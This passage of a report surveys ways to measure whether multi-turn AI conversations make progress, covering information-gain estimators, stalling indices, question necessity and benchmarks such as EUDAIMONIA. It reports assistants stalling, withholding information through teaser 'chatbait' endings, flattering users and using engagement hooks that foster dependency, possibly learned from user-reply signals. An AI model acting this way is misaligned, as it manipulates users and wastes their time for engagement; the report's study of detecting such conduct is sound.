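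The methods can give conflicting results, as two more patients with the same hospital bill show. Carla starts to dispute the charge, learns that she qualifies for a programme that would cancel her whole bill, and leaves with a finished application for it instead. Dan gets a letter addressed to the wrong department, notices the mistake and closes the window without mentioning it.

| Method | Carla, who changed her goal | Dan, who gave up |
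|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the transcript | met, if it notices the change | probably met, as the letter looks complete |
| Check for a dispute on file | not met | not met |
| Model that predicts the ending | probably met | probably met |
| User's own goal and rating | met, if asked at the end | no answer |

Checking the billing office's records is the only method that gives the right result for Dan and the only one that gives a clearly wrong result for Carla.

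### Whether extra turns help

Even a perfect success rate would not show whether the user needed every turn of the conversation. Researchers have tested this by keeping the task the same and varying how many turns the participants spread it over.

*MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) has two copies of the same language model play games in which each has information the other lacks. In one game, each player sees a different position from the same chess match, and they have to work out together which came first. In another, one player describes a photograph and the other has to find it among six. A game lasts 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns, with one message per turn. Each player can write up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) per game, divided equally among its messages, so a player sends one message of up to 128 tokens in a 2-turn game and eight messages of up to 16 in a 16-turn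 game.

Players who can solve a game in 2 turns could spread the same words over more turns, so extra turns should never lower their score. Extra turns should often raise it, because players can ask about what they are missing.

In most of the games, the extra turns did not help. On questions about a pair of pictures, the strongest model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with step-by-step reasoning, fell from 61.5% correct with 2 turns to 58.8% with 16. Without that reasoning, the same model's score rose from 53.2% to 59.3%. In the games about identifying an image, every model did worse when allowed more turns, mainly because the players stopped too early. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than 4 of its 16 turns on average in the photograph game. Scores rose substantially in a game where players had to find the one person who appears in both their lists, but with 16 turns, a program that proposed people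 at random still beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning. Newer Gemini models showed similar trends.

In an earlier study of people playing the photograph game aloud, pairs succeeded 86–91% of the time using only about 60 tokens combined. They had more photographs to choose from, but no limit on what they could say. People seem to accomplish more in a short exchange than these models do.

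In the image games, the models stopped too early, when another question would have helped. A measure that rewarded only short conversations would have encouraged this mistake.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied a situation closer to everyday use. They split complete instructions, such as a maths problem, into pieces. A model received either the whole instruction at once or one piece per turn from a simulated user. In a third version, it received all the pieces in a single message, to check whether the rewording alone lowered performance.

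Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average when the information came in pieces. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. *SeDT* (2026) summarises the results as a 16% fall in the models' underlying ability and a 112% rise in their unreliability, meaning the variation between repeated attempts at the same task. The models tended to guess the missing details, give a full answer too soon, and then stick to it even after the user had supplied those details.

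Researchers have since closed most of this gap in some small models. Chen and colleagues first trained five models to wait or ask when information was missing. They then trained each model to answer at the end of a piecemeal conversation as it would have answered if it had seen everything at once. The table shows the percentage of maths problems that each model solved:

| Model | All at once, before training | In pieces, before training | In pieces, after training |
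|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 |

The share of the gap that training closed is

recovery = (in pieces after − in pieces before) ÷ (all at once before − in pieces before)

For Phi-4 this gives (82.4 − 61.2) ÷ (89.4 − 61.2), or 75%, the lowest of the five. Both Llama models recovered completely, although the smaller one did 7.6 percentage points worse when it received all the pieces at once.

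Conversations averaged about 5.3 turns both before and after training, so an engagement metric based on turn count would have missed the improvement. After training, the models asked short questions instead of writing long answers based on guesses, which reduced the amount of text in conversations by 17–33% in four of the five models.

These results come from about 100 test problems and a cooperative simulated user who never changes the goal. In a small extra test of one model, the simulated user gave false numbers and corrected them later, and the model did about as well as with a fully cooperative user.

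Later studies with other models still find a gap. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models, using questions that require facts from several documents. Spreading a question over several turns lowered scores by 17% when the models answered from memory, and by 11.7% when they could also search the documents using everything the user had said so far. Laban and colleagues used different tasks, so the difference between their 39% loss and this 17% loss does not measure progress between 2025 and 2026. In *ToolTurns* (November 2026), every agent did worse on each of the two follow-up requests than on the first request, and completed less than 40% of whole conversations.

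### Showing users their own progress

Goal tracking can also help users during a conversation. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat window that lists the user's goals and shows whether each reply confirmed, ignored or contradicted them. A separate language model infers the goals from the user's messages and combines or replaces them as the conversation goes on. Users can read the reasons for each verdict and add their own goals, which can help them notice when the system has misunderstood them.

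Twenty people, mostly students in computing fields, tested the idea. Each had 15 minutes to write an article with an AI assistant for two imaginary bosses, whose six demands included both formal and informal language. Ten people used OnGoal, and the other ten used a plainer window that listed the same goals without showing whether they had been met.

The OnGoal users found the task less mentally demanding, rating it 2.7 on average, compared with 3.9 for the other users. The 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of averages consistent with the data, were 2.4–3.0 and 3.2–4.6. The OnGoal users also spent less time reading each reply, 57 seconds compared with 67, but the confidence intervals for reading time overlapped so much that the difference could easily be chance.

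People using OnGoal did not clearly meet more of their goals than people without it. By the system's own verdicts, replies confirmed an average of 3.7 of the six goals with OnGoal and 3.8 without it. But OnGoal users rated how well replies satisfied particular goals at 4.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.1 for the others. Seeing the system's verdicts while answering may have influenced OnGoal users, although they rated the accuracy of those verdicts at only 2.9 out of 5.

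The study had ten people in each group, so it could easily have missed a real difference of half a goal in either direction. It gives some evidence that a visible list of verdicts makes a long conversation less tiring to follow. But it relied on participants' ratings and the system's verdicts instead of outside grades for the finished articles, so OnGoal may have made people feel they were making more progress without improving their work.

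## Measuring how much each turn adds to what the user knows

Whether a user reaches their goal doesn't show how much each turn helped, since they can fail after a mostly useful conversation or succeed after one in which half the turns were wasted. Ideally, researchers would calculate each turn's information gain, which is how much it reduces the user's uncertainty.

The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. If a person gives each possible answer i a probability pᵢ, the entropy is

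H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

and the information gain of turn t is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it, H_{t−1} − H_t. Suppose Ana knows that one of eight hospital offices handles disputes but has no idea which. Her uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A reply that rules out four of the offices gains her 1 bit, and a reply that then names the right one gains the other 2. Hearing the name again gains nothing.

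Even this ideal is an imperfect measure of progress. Suppose Ana is 95% sure that she has 30 days to dispute the bill, and the assistant correctly warns her that the limit may be shorter. If she now thinks both possibilities are equally likely, her entropy has risen from 0.29 bits to 1 bit. The turn has a negative gain, even though the warning may keep her from missing the deadline.

Researchers can test the idea most easily in games, where they can check the measure against a clear result instead of someone's opinion of the questions. In *GuessingGame* (2025), one language model had to identify a hidden object by asking another model questions. Over 858 games, a one-standard-deviation increase in information gained was associated with a 43% shorter expected game.

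In that game, however, the model asking the questions is the one that learns. *Ask to Be Sure* (2026) also measures what the assistant learns, using the amount a user's reply reduces its uncertainty about what to recommend as a training reward. In Ana's case, the user needs to learn, and nobody can read the probabilities in her head.

### An estimate from the text alone

GaussianIG, a method published in June 2026, estimates the gain from the words of the conversation. Its developers picture what the user needs to know as an unknown point in the space of embeddings, with a cloud of uncertainty around it. Each relevant sentence from the assistant narrows the cloud in the direction of that sentence's embedding. For each turn, the program does the following:

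1. It splits the reply into sentences and bullet points.
2. It computes an embedding z for each sentence and an embedding q for the user's question.
3. It gives each sentence a relevance weight w, the cosine of the angle between z and q. The weight is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Weights below 0.05 become 0.
4. It updates a *precision matrix* J, which records how narrow the cloud is in every direction: J_t = J_{t−1} + Σ (w/σ²) z zᵀ. The term z zᵀ adds precision only along z, and σ² sets how much doubt a single sentence leaves.
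5. It scores the turn as ½ (ln det J_t − ln det J_{t−1}), where det is the determinant.

The score in the last step comes from the entropy of a bell curve, which is ½ ln(2πe·v) for variance v. With a single direction, the precision J is 1/v, so the entropy is ½ ln(2πe) − ½ ln J. The entropy before the turn minus the entropy after it is ½ ln J_t − ½ ln J_{t−1}, because the constant cancels. With many directions, the determinant of J replaces the single number, because it measures how small the whole cloud has become.

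A simple example has two directions, one for which office handles disputes and one for the deadline. Both start with a precision of 1, and each sentence adds 1 to the precision in its own direction.

| What the assistant tells Ben | Precision, office | Precision, deadline | det J | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| The billing office handles disputes | 2 | 1 | 2 | ½ ln 2 = 0.347 |
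| The same point again | 3 | 1 | 3 | ½ ln(3/2) = 0.203 |
| The same point a third time | 4 | 1 | 4 | ½ ln(4/3) = 0.144 |
| He has 18 days left | 4 | 2 | 8 | ½ ln(8/4) = 0.347 |

The deadline scores as high as the first mention of the office because nothing before it had narrowed the cloud in that direction. The four replies' scores add up to ½ ln 8 = 1.04, whatever the order of the replies.

Real sentences often overlap, and then the score falls between that of a new point and that of a repetition. When the assistant corrected the account number in Ana's letter, the new sentence had almost the same embedding as the old one. If the cosine between them was 0.99, the correction scored ½ ln(1 + 0.98/2 + 0.02) = 0.206. Repeating the wrong number word for word would have scored 0.203, so the estimator barely distinguishes the correction from a repetition.

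### What the formula rewards

Each repetition of a point adds less to the score than the one before, but it always adds something. If all an assistant did was tell Ben twelve times to contact the billing office, his conversation would score ½ ln 13 = 1.28, as much as 3.7 unrelated new points. Ana's conversation, with twelve unrelated new points, would score 4.16. The formula ranks the two conversations correctly but scores Ben's much too high.

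Repetition loses value faster when σ² is smaller. In the example, a second telling is worth 59% of the first. At the method's default σ² of 0.25, a fully relevant sentence adds 4 to the precision instead of 1, and the second telling is worth 37% of the first.

The developers observed the same pattern in an artificial dialogue in which a model had to guess a city from yes-or-no answers. From turn 5, one version of the model asked questions whose answers it already had, so its true gain was zero. Its estimated gain fell well below that of a version that kept asking new questions, but stayed above zero.

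The total score can also never fall, because each sentence either adds precision or, if it is irrelevant, adds nothing. Suppose the assistant tells Ana that she has 18 days, then 30, then that it is not sure. She becomes more confused, yet the score rises. The developers chose this behaviour by fixing σ² in advance, which keeps the calculation fast. If the model also estimated how reliable its source was, its uncertainty could rise when the source contradicted itself.

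The formula's most serious weakness is that it uses the direction of a sentence's embedding but not whether the sentence is true. Weighing a parcel a second time makes the estimated weight more precise by the same amount whatever number the scale shows, even if the scale is broken. Similarly, "you have 18 days" and "you have 80 days" get about the same score because they concern the same question and have similar embeddings. If the second is false, Ben could miss his deadline after a turn that scored as progress.

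The developers tested this with pairs of statements that differed in one fact, such as the right or wrong capital of a country. At the default setting, the true statement scored higher in about 66% of pairs. Raising the relevance weight to a higher power, which penalises less relevant sentences more, increased this to as much as 93%, and a larger embedding model came close to 100% at many settings. Embedding models have presumably learned to associate Germany with Berlin, which places the true answer closer to the question, but they cannot have learned facts specific to one user, such as how many days Ana has left to dispute her bill.

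### How well the scores match preferences

To check the estimator against people's judgements, its developers used three public collections of rated conversations. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced two of them. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, and experts voted on which of two models handled each one better. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public put their own questions to two unnamed models at once and vote for the one they prefer. The third collection comes from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), in which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 256,000 replies for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following.

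For each pair of conversations, the developers predicted that the one with the higher total gain would be preferred. They left out ties, so guessing would be right half the time. They gave the same task to six language models acting as judges.

| Collection | Who supplied the labels | GaussianIG | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | experts | 84.0% | 72.3–81.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | members of the public | 65.8% | 60.2–66.4% |
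| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 71.6% | 69.2–71.4% |

GaussianIG's result on MT-Bench is high. Zheng and colleagues found that two people who both had a preference on that benchmark agreed 81% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because GaussianIG was scored against the majority vote, which is easier to predict than one person's vote.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the LLM judges. Each judge scored every conversation from 1 to 10 in whole numbers, without seeing the other conversation in the pair. If a judge gave both the same score, the developers counted that as a wrong answer. GaussianIG rarely ties because its scores are decimals. All six judges date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

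GaussianIG's clearest advantage is speed. On a laptop, it scored 100 pairs from MT-Bench in 86 seconds, while the judges took between 132 and 633 seconds over the internet. With a tiny embedding model and no graphics processor, it took 7 seconds and still matched 80% of the preferences. Unlike a judge, it also gives the same score every time, as long as the embedding model doesn't change.

The developers also tested whether the method needs its running record of what the assistant has already covered, by replacing it with a simple sum of how similar each reply was to the conversation so far. On the MT-Bench pairs with a clear majority, this version matched 44.5% of preferences, worse than guessing. A reply that closely resembles the earlier conversation may be relevant or may just be repetitive, and similarity alone does not distinguish the two.

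### Padding

A measure of information should not rise just because a reply gets longer. Early LLM judges often preferred longer replies that added no information. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and had GPT-4 put a reworded copy of each list in front of the original. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in only 2.

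In a test of GaussianIG, text was added to 100 replies from UltraFeedback, up to twice the original length. With one small embedding model, irrelevant text raised the score by 0.5%, repeated text by 2.5%, and new, relevant text by 105%. Other embedding models gave similar results.

This is good evidence that the score does not simply measure length, but it has two weaknesses. First, the developers used embedding similarity to choose which added text was relevant or irrelevant, and the method's relevance weight also depends on embedding similarity, so the method was likely to pass that part of the test. Second, by the formula, that much repetition should have raised the score by considerably more than 2.5%, so the test may have treated exact copies differently. An assistant that stalls usually rewords what it has already written, and the result may not apply to reworded text.

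### What the labels leave out

UltraFeedback has separate scores for helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty, and GaussianIG matched the helpfulness scores more closely than the other two. This is expected because the formula doesn't measure whether claims are true.

None of the three collections records what happened to the person afterwards. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena contain votes for the preferred answer, and UltraFeedback contains another model's ratings. A match of 84% shows that people tend to prefer replies with more relevant, varied content, but not that they learned more from them or reached their goals more often.

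The tests also provide little evidence about long conversations. MT-Bench conversations have two turns, and each UltraFeedback score is for a single reply to an instruction. In artificial 15-turn conversations, the estimated gain fell when replies became repetitive and recovered when new information appeared. It is still unknown whether the score could identify the wasted turns in a real conversation like Ben's.

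Gorle, Yadav and Weissman propose two measures in *Quantifying Information Gain and Redundancy in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. The first is the number of bits of new information in each reply. The second is the *token waste ratio*, the share of a reply that is redundant given the earlier conversation. If 150 of a reply's 200 tokens repeat earlier points, its ratio is 0.75. A company could use the ratio to find padded replies, even ones that also contain something new. But a false statement can be as new as a true one, so accuracy needs a separate check.

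### Counting correct facts

The direct way to include accuracy is to list the facts that a good answer should contain and count how many the assistant supplies. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *KnowMT-Bench*, did this for 801 questions about medicine, finance and law, whose answers contain 4,467 facts in total. They calculate the *tokens per correct fact*:

tokens per correct fact = length of the answer in tokens ÷ number of required facts it states correctly

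An answer of 300 tokens with three of the required facts scores 100, and lower is better. The benchmark averages these scores over all questions. An answer with no correct facts can't be scored this way because it would require dividing by zero, so it receives the worst score from the other questions. The average therefore reflects missing knowledge as well as wordiness.

Each model answered every question twice, once on its own and once at the end of a conversation of two to five turns. In the longer version, people had prepared the earlier questions and the model wrote its own answers to them. Of the 13 models, 12 used more tokens per correct fact in the longer version, and for 11 the increase was statistically significant. Some of the results were:

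| Model | Question on its own | At the end of a conversation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 226 | 255 | +13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 280 | 303 | +8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 339 | 444 | +31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 367 | 544 | +48% |
| QwQ 32B | 526 | 468 | −11% |

Eight of the 13 models covered a slightly larger share of the required facts at the end of a conversation, but surrounded them with more text. Answers became wordier as the preceding conversation got longer.

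Much of this waste is avoidable. When the researchers had Qwen2.5 32B pick out the relevant parts of the conversation before answering, its tokens per correct fact fell from 434 to 319. That was fewer than the 365 it needed with no conversation.

KnowMT-Bench uses a language model to count facts, and the model makes some mistakes. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed facts and wrongly credited ones, was 83.6% on 1,687 decisions that three people had also made. Replacing the model with GPT-4o changed the scores but not the main finding.

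The benchmark scores only the last answer, which is a larger problem for measuring progress. If the assistant explained a point in turn 2 and sensibly does not repeat it in turn 4, it gets no credit for that point. If it repeats the point, the repetition counts as a correct fact. The benchmark excludes redundant questions, which reduces the problem, but related questions can still share facts.

*Useless but Safe?* (2026) avoids this by keeping one checklist for the whole conversation and crediting each item only once, so a repeated item scores exactly zero, unlike in GaussianIG. In the tests where users added nothing about what they wanted, the share of redundant content rose from 44.2% at turn 4 to 59.2% by turn 12.

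When users did clarify what they wanted, redundancy started lower, at 36.2%, but reached 77.4% by turn 12. By then the models had covered most of the checklist and had little left to add. High redundancy can therefore mean either that the assistant has been unhelpful from the start or that it has finished and the conversation should end. Counting the checklist items already covered distinguishes the two cases.

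With such a checklist, a company could calculate tokens per new correct fact for Ana and Ben. If both assistants wrote 2,400 tokens and each settled point counted as one fact, Ana's conversation would take 200 tokens per fact and Ben's 2,400. This separates them more clearly than GaussianIG does, but somebody has to write the checklist first, which is slow but possible for exam-style questions. For millions of private conversations, a language model would have to guess what each person needed to know, so the difficulty of inferring goals would return.

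### What a transcript can't show

All of these methods compare each reply only with the earlier conversation, not with what the user knew before it began. GaussianIG starts every user with the same precision matrix. If Ben had worked in a billing office for ten years, telling him to contact one would still score 0.347.

To tell whether a reply is new, a judge needs to know what the listener has already heard, but the judge can usually tell from the reply whether it is on topic. Chen, Lau and Frermann (2026), in *CIG*, had people rate how much each contribution to televised debates and community meetings advanced the discussion, then had GPT-5 score the contributions with different amounts of background. When GPT-5 was given only the topic as background, its novelty scores for the debates changed by an average of 0.76 points on a four-point scale, while its relevance scores changed by only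 0.15.

The same study gives reason for caution about using people's impressions as the standard. The automatic measure that best predicted their ratings counted how often a contribution changed a running list of each speaker's claims. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.73, compared with 0.70 for the length of the contribution alone. Longer contributions often contain more, but people may also mistake length for substance.

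A transcript also cannot show whether the user understood. In one MT-Bench question, the user asks the assistant to explain how economic indicators are related, and then to explain it again "like I'm five". The second answer repeats the content of the first, so a formula that discounts repetition gives it less credit. But a user who could not follow the first answer would learn only from the second. A measure that penalized every repetition would push an assistant towards dense answers that few people can use.

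What a user learns also depends on whether they believe the assistant. The assistant may correctly tell Ana that she can pay the undisputed $1,170 now without giving up her claim. If she doesn't trust it and pays the full bill to be safe, her knowledge has not really changed, although the transcript contains a correct and relevant new fact. Ben, by contrast, may accept everything the assistant says, including its mistakes.

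Some of the progress comes from the user. GaussianIG uses only the assistant's replies as evidence, so it doesn't count what Ana found in her own records in turn 3. A good question from the assistant may have prompted her to look, but the formula scores only the question's wording.

Users' later messages provide some clues about what they have learned. If Ana asks which documents to attach to her dispute, she has probably understood that she can file one. But people often write "thanks, that makes sense" when they haven't understood, and many leave without replying. To find out what someone has learned, a researcher has to test them, preferably before and after the conversation.

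## Detecting circular conversations, stalling and teaser endings

Testing what people have learned takes too long to help anyone during a conversation. To catch Ben's stall before he has spent twelve turns on it, a company needs a warning based only on the transcript within a turn or two.

### The Stalling Index

*Dialogue Telemetry* (Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and Guo, 2026) defines such a warning for systems that interview people, like a rescue robot questioning a witness about a missing hiker. The system has a list of subjects to cover, including the hiker's location, appearance and medical needs. After every answer, it updates a score from 0 to 1 for how complete its information on each subject is. The *gain* is the rise in that score.

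The *Stalling Index* is high when the system keeps asking about one subject, the answers stay similar and the gain is small. When the latest question returns to a subject from the last few turns, the index is

SI = β × (r − 1)/W × D + (1 − β) × (1 + c)/2 × D

D = 1 − min(1, λ × gain)

- **Repetition.** W is the length of the window, which is three turns, and r is the number of questions on the subject within it. Two questions give (r − 1)/W = 1/3, and three give 2/3.
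- **Similarity.** c is the cosine between embeddings of the answers on that subject before and after the latest one. The formula converts it to a scale from 0 to 1.
- **Damping.** D shrinks both terms when the system has learned something. With λ = 5, a gain of 0.2 or more reduces the index to zero.
- **Blend.** β = 0.5 gives repetition and similarity equal weight.

If no subject comes up twice in the window, the index is zero. The system flags a stall when the index exceeds 0.20.

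Suppose the robot asks about location twice within three turns, the similarity is 0.9 and the second answer brings a gain of 0.02. Then D is 0.9, the repetition term is 0.30 and the similarity term is 0.855, so the index is 0.58. Other cases follow in the same way:

| Questions on the subject in three turns | Similarity | Gain | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
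| 2 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |

The similarity term compares the running total of all answers on the subject with the total before the latest answer. The new total contains the old one, so the two always overlap. Even when two answers are completely unrelated, the cosine is 0.71, and with a gain of 0.02 the index would be 0.53. Whether the system flags a repeated subject therefore depends almost entirely on the gain.

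Panagopoulos and colleagues tested the index on two scripted 20-turn interviews, with answers that a language model had written in advance. One interview moved efficiently through the subjects, and the index never crossed the threshold. In the other, the researchers planted two stalls, one of three turns about location and one of five turns about medical needs. The index detected both stalls and averaged between 0.25 and 0.45 during them. These values are lower than the plain formula would give, probably because the researchers also scaled the scores by subject and compressed the highest ones.

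The test was easy to pass because the researchers defined a stall as consecutive questions on one subject with a gain of at most 0.05 each, which is nearly what the formula measures. Nobody checked whether people would call the same turns a waste of time. There were no false alarms in 20 turns, but that is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14% per turn.

These interviews collect information from the person, whereas Ben needs help from the assistant. To monitor his conversation, a company would have to compare the assistant's replies instead of the user's answers, and score the gain by what Ben has learned or done. It would also need a list of subjects, which nobody writes for a disputed bill, so a language model would have to draft one from his first message and revise it if his goal changed.

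The result would depend heavily on how broad those subjects are. From turn 6 to turn 11, Ben's assistant offers sympathy, a summary and a letter, then asks about the letter's tone, offers more sympathy and asks for the bill. The index stays at zero if each of these counts as its own subject, because none recurs within three turns, but it rises at once if they all count as "the dispute".

The index has one advantage over GaussianIG, which could barely distinguish Ana's corrected account number from a repetition. If a judge gives the correction a gain of 0.2, the index falls to zero however similar the two letters are. But this relies on the judge to tell the correction from a repetition, which is the difficult part.

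### Wandering, lost information and complaints

A simpler detector measures how far each message moves from the ones before it, without a judge or a list of subjects. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *YIELD*, call this *progression*. If each message is compared only with the previous one, the formula is

P = average of (1 − cosine between a message's embedding and the previous message's)

The version they used looks back five messages and gives the nearest one about half the weight.

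This score can be high even when a conversation is only wandering. De Lima and Yang calculated it for real interviews and court hearings, then again with the turns shuffled at random. The real conversations averaged between 0.71 and 0.76, depending on the type, and the shuffled ones between 0.80 and 0.85. They therefore treat the human range as the standard instead of assuming that higher is better. Even so, an assistant that changed the subject at every turn would outscore the one that helped Ana revise her letter.

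Human raters also disagreed with the metric. Models given only instructions, with no training on real interviews, scored below the human conversations on the metric in every domain. But crowd workers rated one such model's questions 4.25 out of 5 for progression, compared with 3.89 for the real interviewers' questions. De Lima and Yang suggest that the workers rewarded longer, more polished questions.

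An LLM judge can look for specific faults instead. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, tested voice agents that handle requests such as flight changes, using simulated callers. Their progression judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, reads the whole conversation and checks for four kinds of fault:

- using a tool, such as a database search, when the agent already has the result;
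- losing information, for instance by asking again for something the caller has provided;
- restating what the caller has already heard, except in one final recap;
- asking vague or unnecessary questions, or failing to ask when a request is unclear.

The judge rates each kind of fault as absent, isolated or serious. A conversation fails if any fault is serious or if at least three kinds appear. Across 12 systems, 18.8% of conversations failed, 42.4% passed with minor faults and 38.8% had none.

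Ben's conversation would almost certainly fail, because the assistant twice asks for a bill he has already pasted and once asks which charge worries him. The judge would be less likely to flag the teaser, since withholding information is not on its list.

Bogavelli and colleagues also compared the judge with human annotators, using a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. On the three-point overall rating, agreement was 0.85 between the judge and a person and 0.77 between two people. On the simpler question of whether a conversation should pass, the figures were 0.66 and 0.55. So even trained annotators often disagree about whether a conversation moved forward well enough.

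Users' messages can also show that a conversation has stalled. "I already sent you that" is a clear sign, and a rephrased request often means that the last reply missed the point. In the study of Bing's long sessions, people who were struggling kept rephrasing their query. A monitor could compare each user message with the earlier ones and flag those that repeat a request without adding any detail.

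Rephrasing can also be progress, as when someone slowly works out what kind of essay they want. Many people never complain. Ben enjoyed his conversation, and Dan, whose letter had the wrong address, closed the window without commenting. A complaint is therefore good evidence of a problem, but we can't infer much either way when there isn't one.

### Telling a needed question from a stalling one

Many stalling turns are questions, as are many of the most useful turns. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the answer would change what the assistant does next. Asking Ana whether she has already paid the bill passes this test, because if she has, her letter should request a refund instead of a correction. Asking Ben which charge worries him fails, because he has already said. Asking him about the letter's tone is borderline, since the assistant could write a plain letter and let him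 change it.

Even a question that passes may not be worth a turn. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Ana has already paid, and that fixing a letter that wrongly assumes she hasn't would take two turns. Guessing adds 0.6 turns on average and asking adds one, so the assistant should write the letter and state its assumption. If a wrong letter could make her miss the deadline, it should ask first.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) makes the test exact by using problems with missing facts. A set of facts is *sufficient* if knowing them would settle the answer, whatever they turned out to be. The smallest sufficient set contains k facts. A question is needed if it asks for one of those facts, and the model should stop asking once the answer is settled. The study covers 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge,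 but the general knowledge part is an open guessing game without a predefined k.

The models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, almost always recognised that something was missing but underestimated how much. In logic problems with two missing facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. When they had to name the missing facts without knowing how many there were, no model chose exactly the right set in more than 40% of problems with two missing facts or 20% of problems with three.

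Models often stopped asking questions too early. In the logic problems, models that took more turns tended to gather enough information more often, and this correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.66 as more facts were missing. Models usually recovered from a poor first question. When only the second question was useful, 12 of the 14 models gathered enough information at a rate within five percentage points of their rate when the first question was useful.

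A detector that treated every extra question as a stall would therefore penalise some of the most successful conversations. The order of questions can also matter. In the medical problems, where one finding determines which test makes sense next, models gave fewer correct answers when they asked the right questions in the wrong order.

These problems are more forgiving than real conversations, because every question counts the same and the model nearly always gets a usable answer. Ben might not know the answer, or might lose patience and leave.

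Some researchers judge questions by how people react to them. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) examines the user's next message after a model asks a question, recording, for example, whether that message contains a question. A teaser that prompted "What is it?" would do well by this standard. The paper presents these reactions as signs of behaviour, not direct measures of curiosity or engagement.

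*Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) reports an A/B test of a shopping assistant that gathered more context before recommending products. Conversations grew longer, as intended. Purchases rose slightly, but not significantly in statistical terms, so the test does not show whether the extra questions helped people choose.

### Teaser endings

In March 2026, ChatGPT users on Reddit began sharing replies that ended like Ben's. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes an answer about a haircut that ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" without naming it. Another reply offered to reveal a "life changing hack" that would take three minutes.

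In an ordinary offer, the assistant says what the user would get. "If you want, I can shorten the letter" lets Ana decide whether another turn is worth her time. A teaser leaves out what she would need to know to decide, and often that information belonged in the original answer. If there is a phrase that billing offices find hard to ignore, Ben's assistant should have included it when he asked for help.

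OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a 16 March update to GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that "reduces teaser-style phrasing" such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". OpenAI gave no figures for how common such endings had been or how much the update reduced them. In May, Axios reported in *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* that the model's successor, GPT-5.5 Instant, avoids unnecessary follow-up questions when people want casual advice.

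The cause of the teaser endings is not public. MediaCat offered two guesses and received no comment from OpenAI. The first was that OpenAI's work on longer conversations in GPT-5.4 had led the model to prompt for more, which fits poorly with the release notes because the March correction was to GPT-5.3 Instant. The second was that people in testing had replied more often to such endings, which trained the model to produce them. That is plausible, and OpenAI does track how often people return, but no published evidence connects the teasers to replies in testing or to this tracking.

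A third possibility is that the hooks were an unintended result of OpenAI's 3 March update to GPT-5.3 Instant, which aimed to reduce "unnecessary dead ends" in conversation. A model that learned to avoid dead ends might start adding hooks. OpenAI has not linked the two changes.

A company could test for teasers by having a simulated user reply "yes, please" to the assistant's offer. A judge could then check whether the next message contains the promised information and whether it should have been in the previous one. According to MediaCat, some users claim that the promised information doesn't exist or never arrives, and this test would catch both problems. It would also work better than a filter for wording such as "If you want", which would flag Ana's useful offer and miss any teaser phrased differently.

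### Benchmarks for retention-seeking

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for *engagement hooks*, defined as tactics that extend the conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. This definition would include teaser endings. The benchmark covers nine faults in all, including flattery and failing to disclose that the assistant is an AI.

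The benchmark contains 969 opening messages. 322 come directly from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and language models produced the rest by rewriting real messages. Three older models answered every message, and a judge recorded which faults appeared. A newer model then answers the same message, and the judge checks its reply for those faults, for a total of 3,147 checks.

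Of the 26 models tested, Grok 4.7 had the lowest overall violation rate, at 13.8% of checks, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 19.2%. The rate was 28.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 60% for the open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen models. Grok 3, which xAI released 19 months before Grok 4.7, had the highest rate, at 67.3%.

These rates combine all nine faults, so they do not show which model uses the fewest engagement hooks. They are also higher than the rates people encounter in ordinary use, because the benchmark selects messages that have provoked these faults before. Hooks were not among the three most common faults, which were not disclosing that the assistant is an AI, presenting it as a replacement for human relationships, and flattery.

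A hook in one reply may matter only several turns later, so Huang, Zhu and colleagues added 229 conversations of two to five turns. Grok 4.7 failed 20.1% of the checks on these conversations and GPT-6 Astra failed 24.0%, though some increase was likely because each check covered several replies. The test could detect a hook but not measure whether it kept anyone talking, because the user's messages came from the original conversations and did not respond to the new model's replies.

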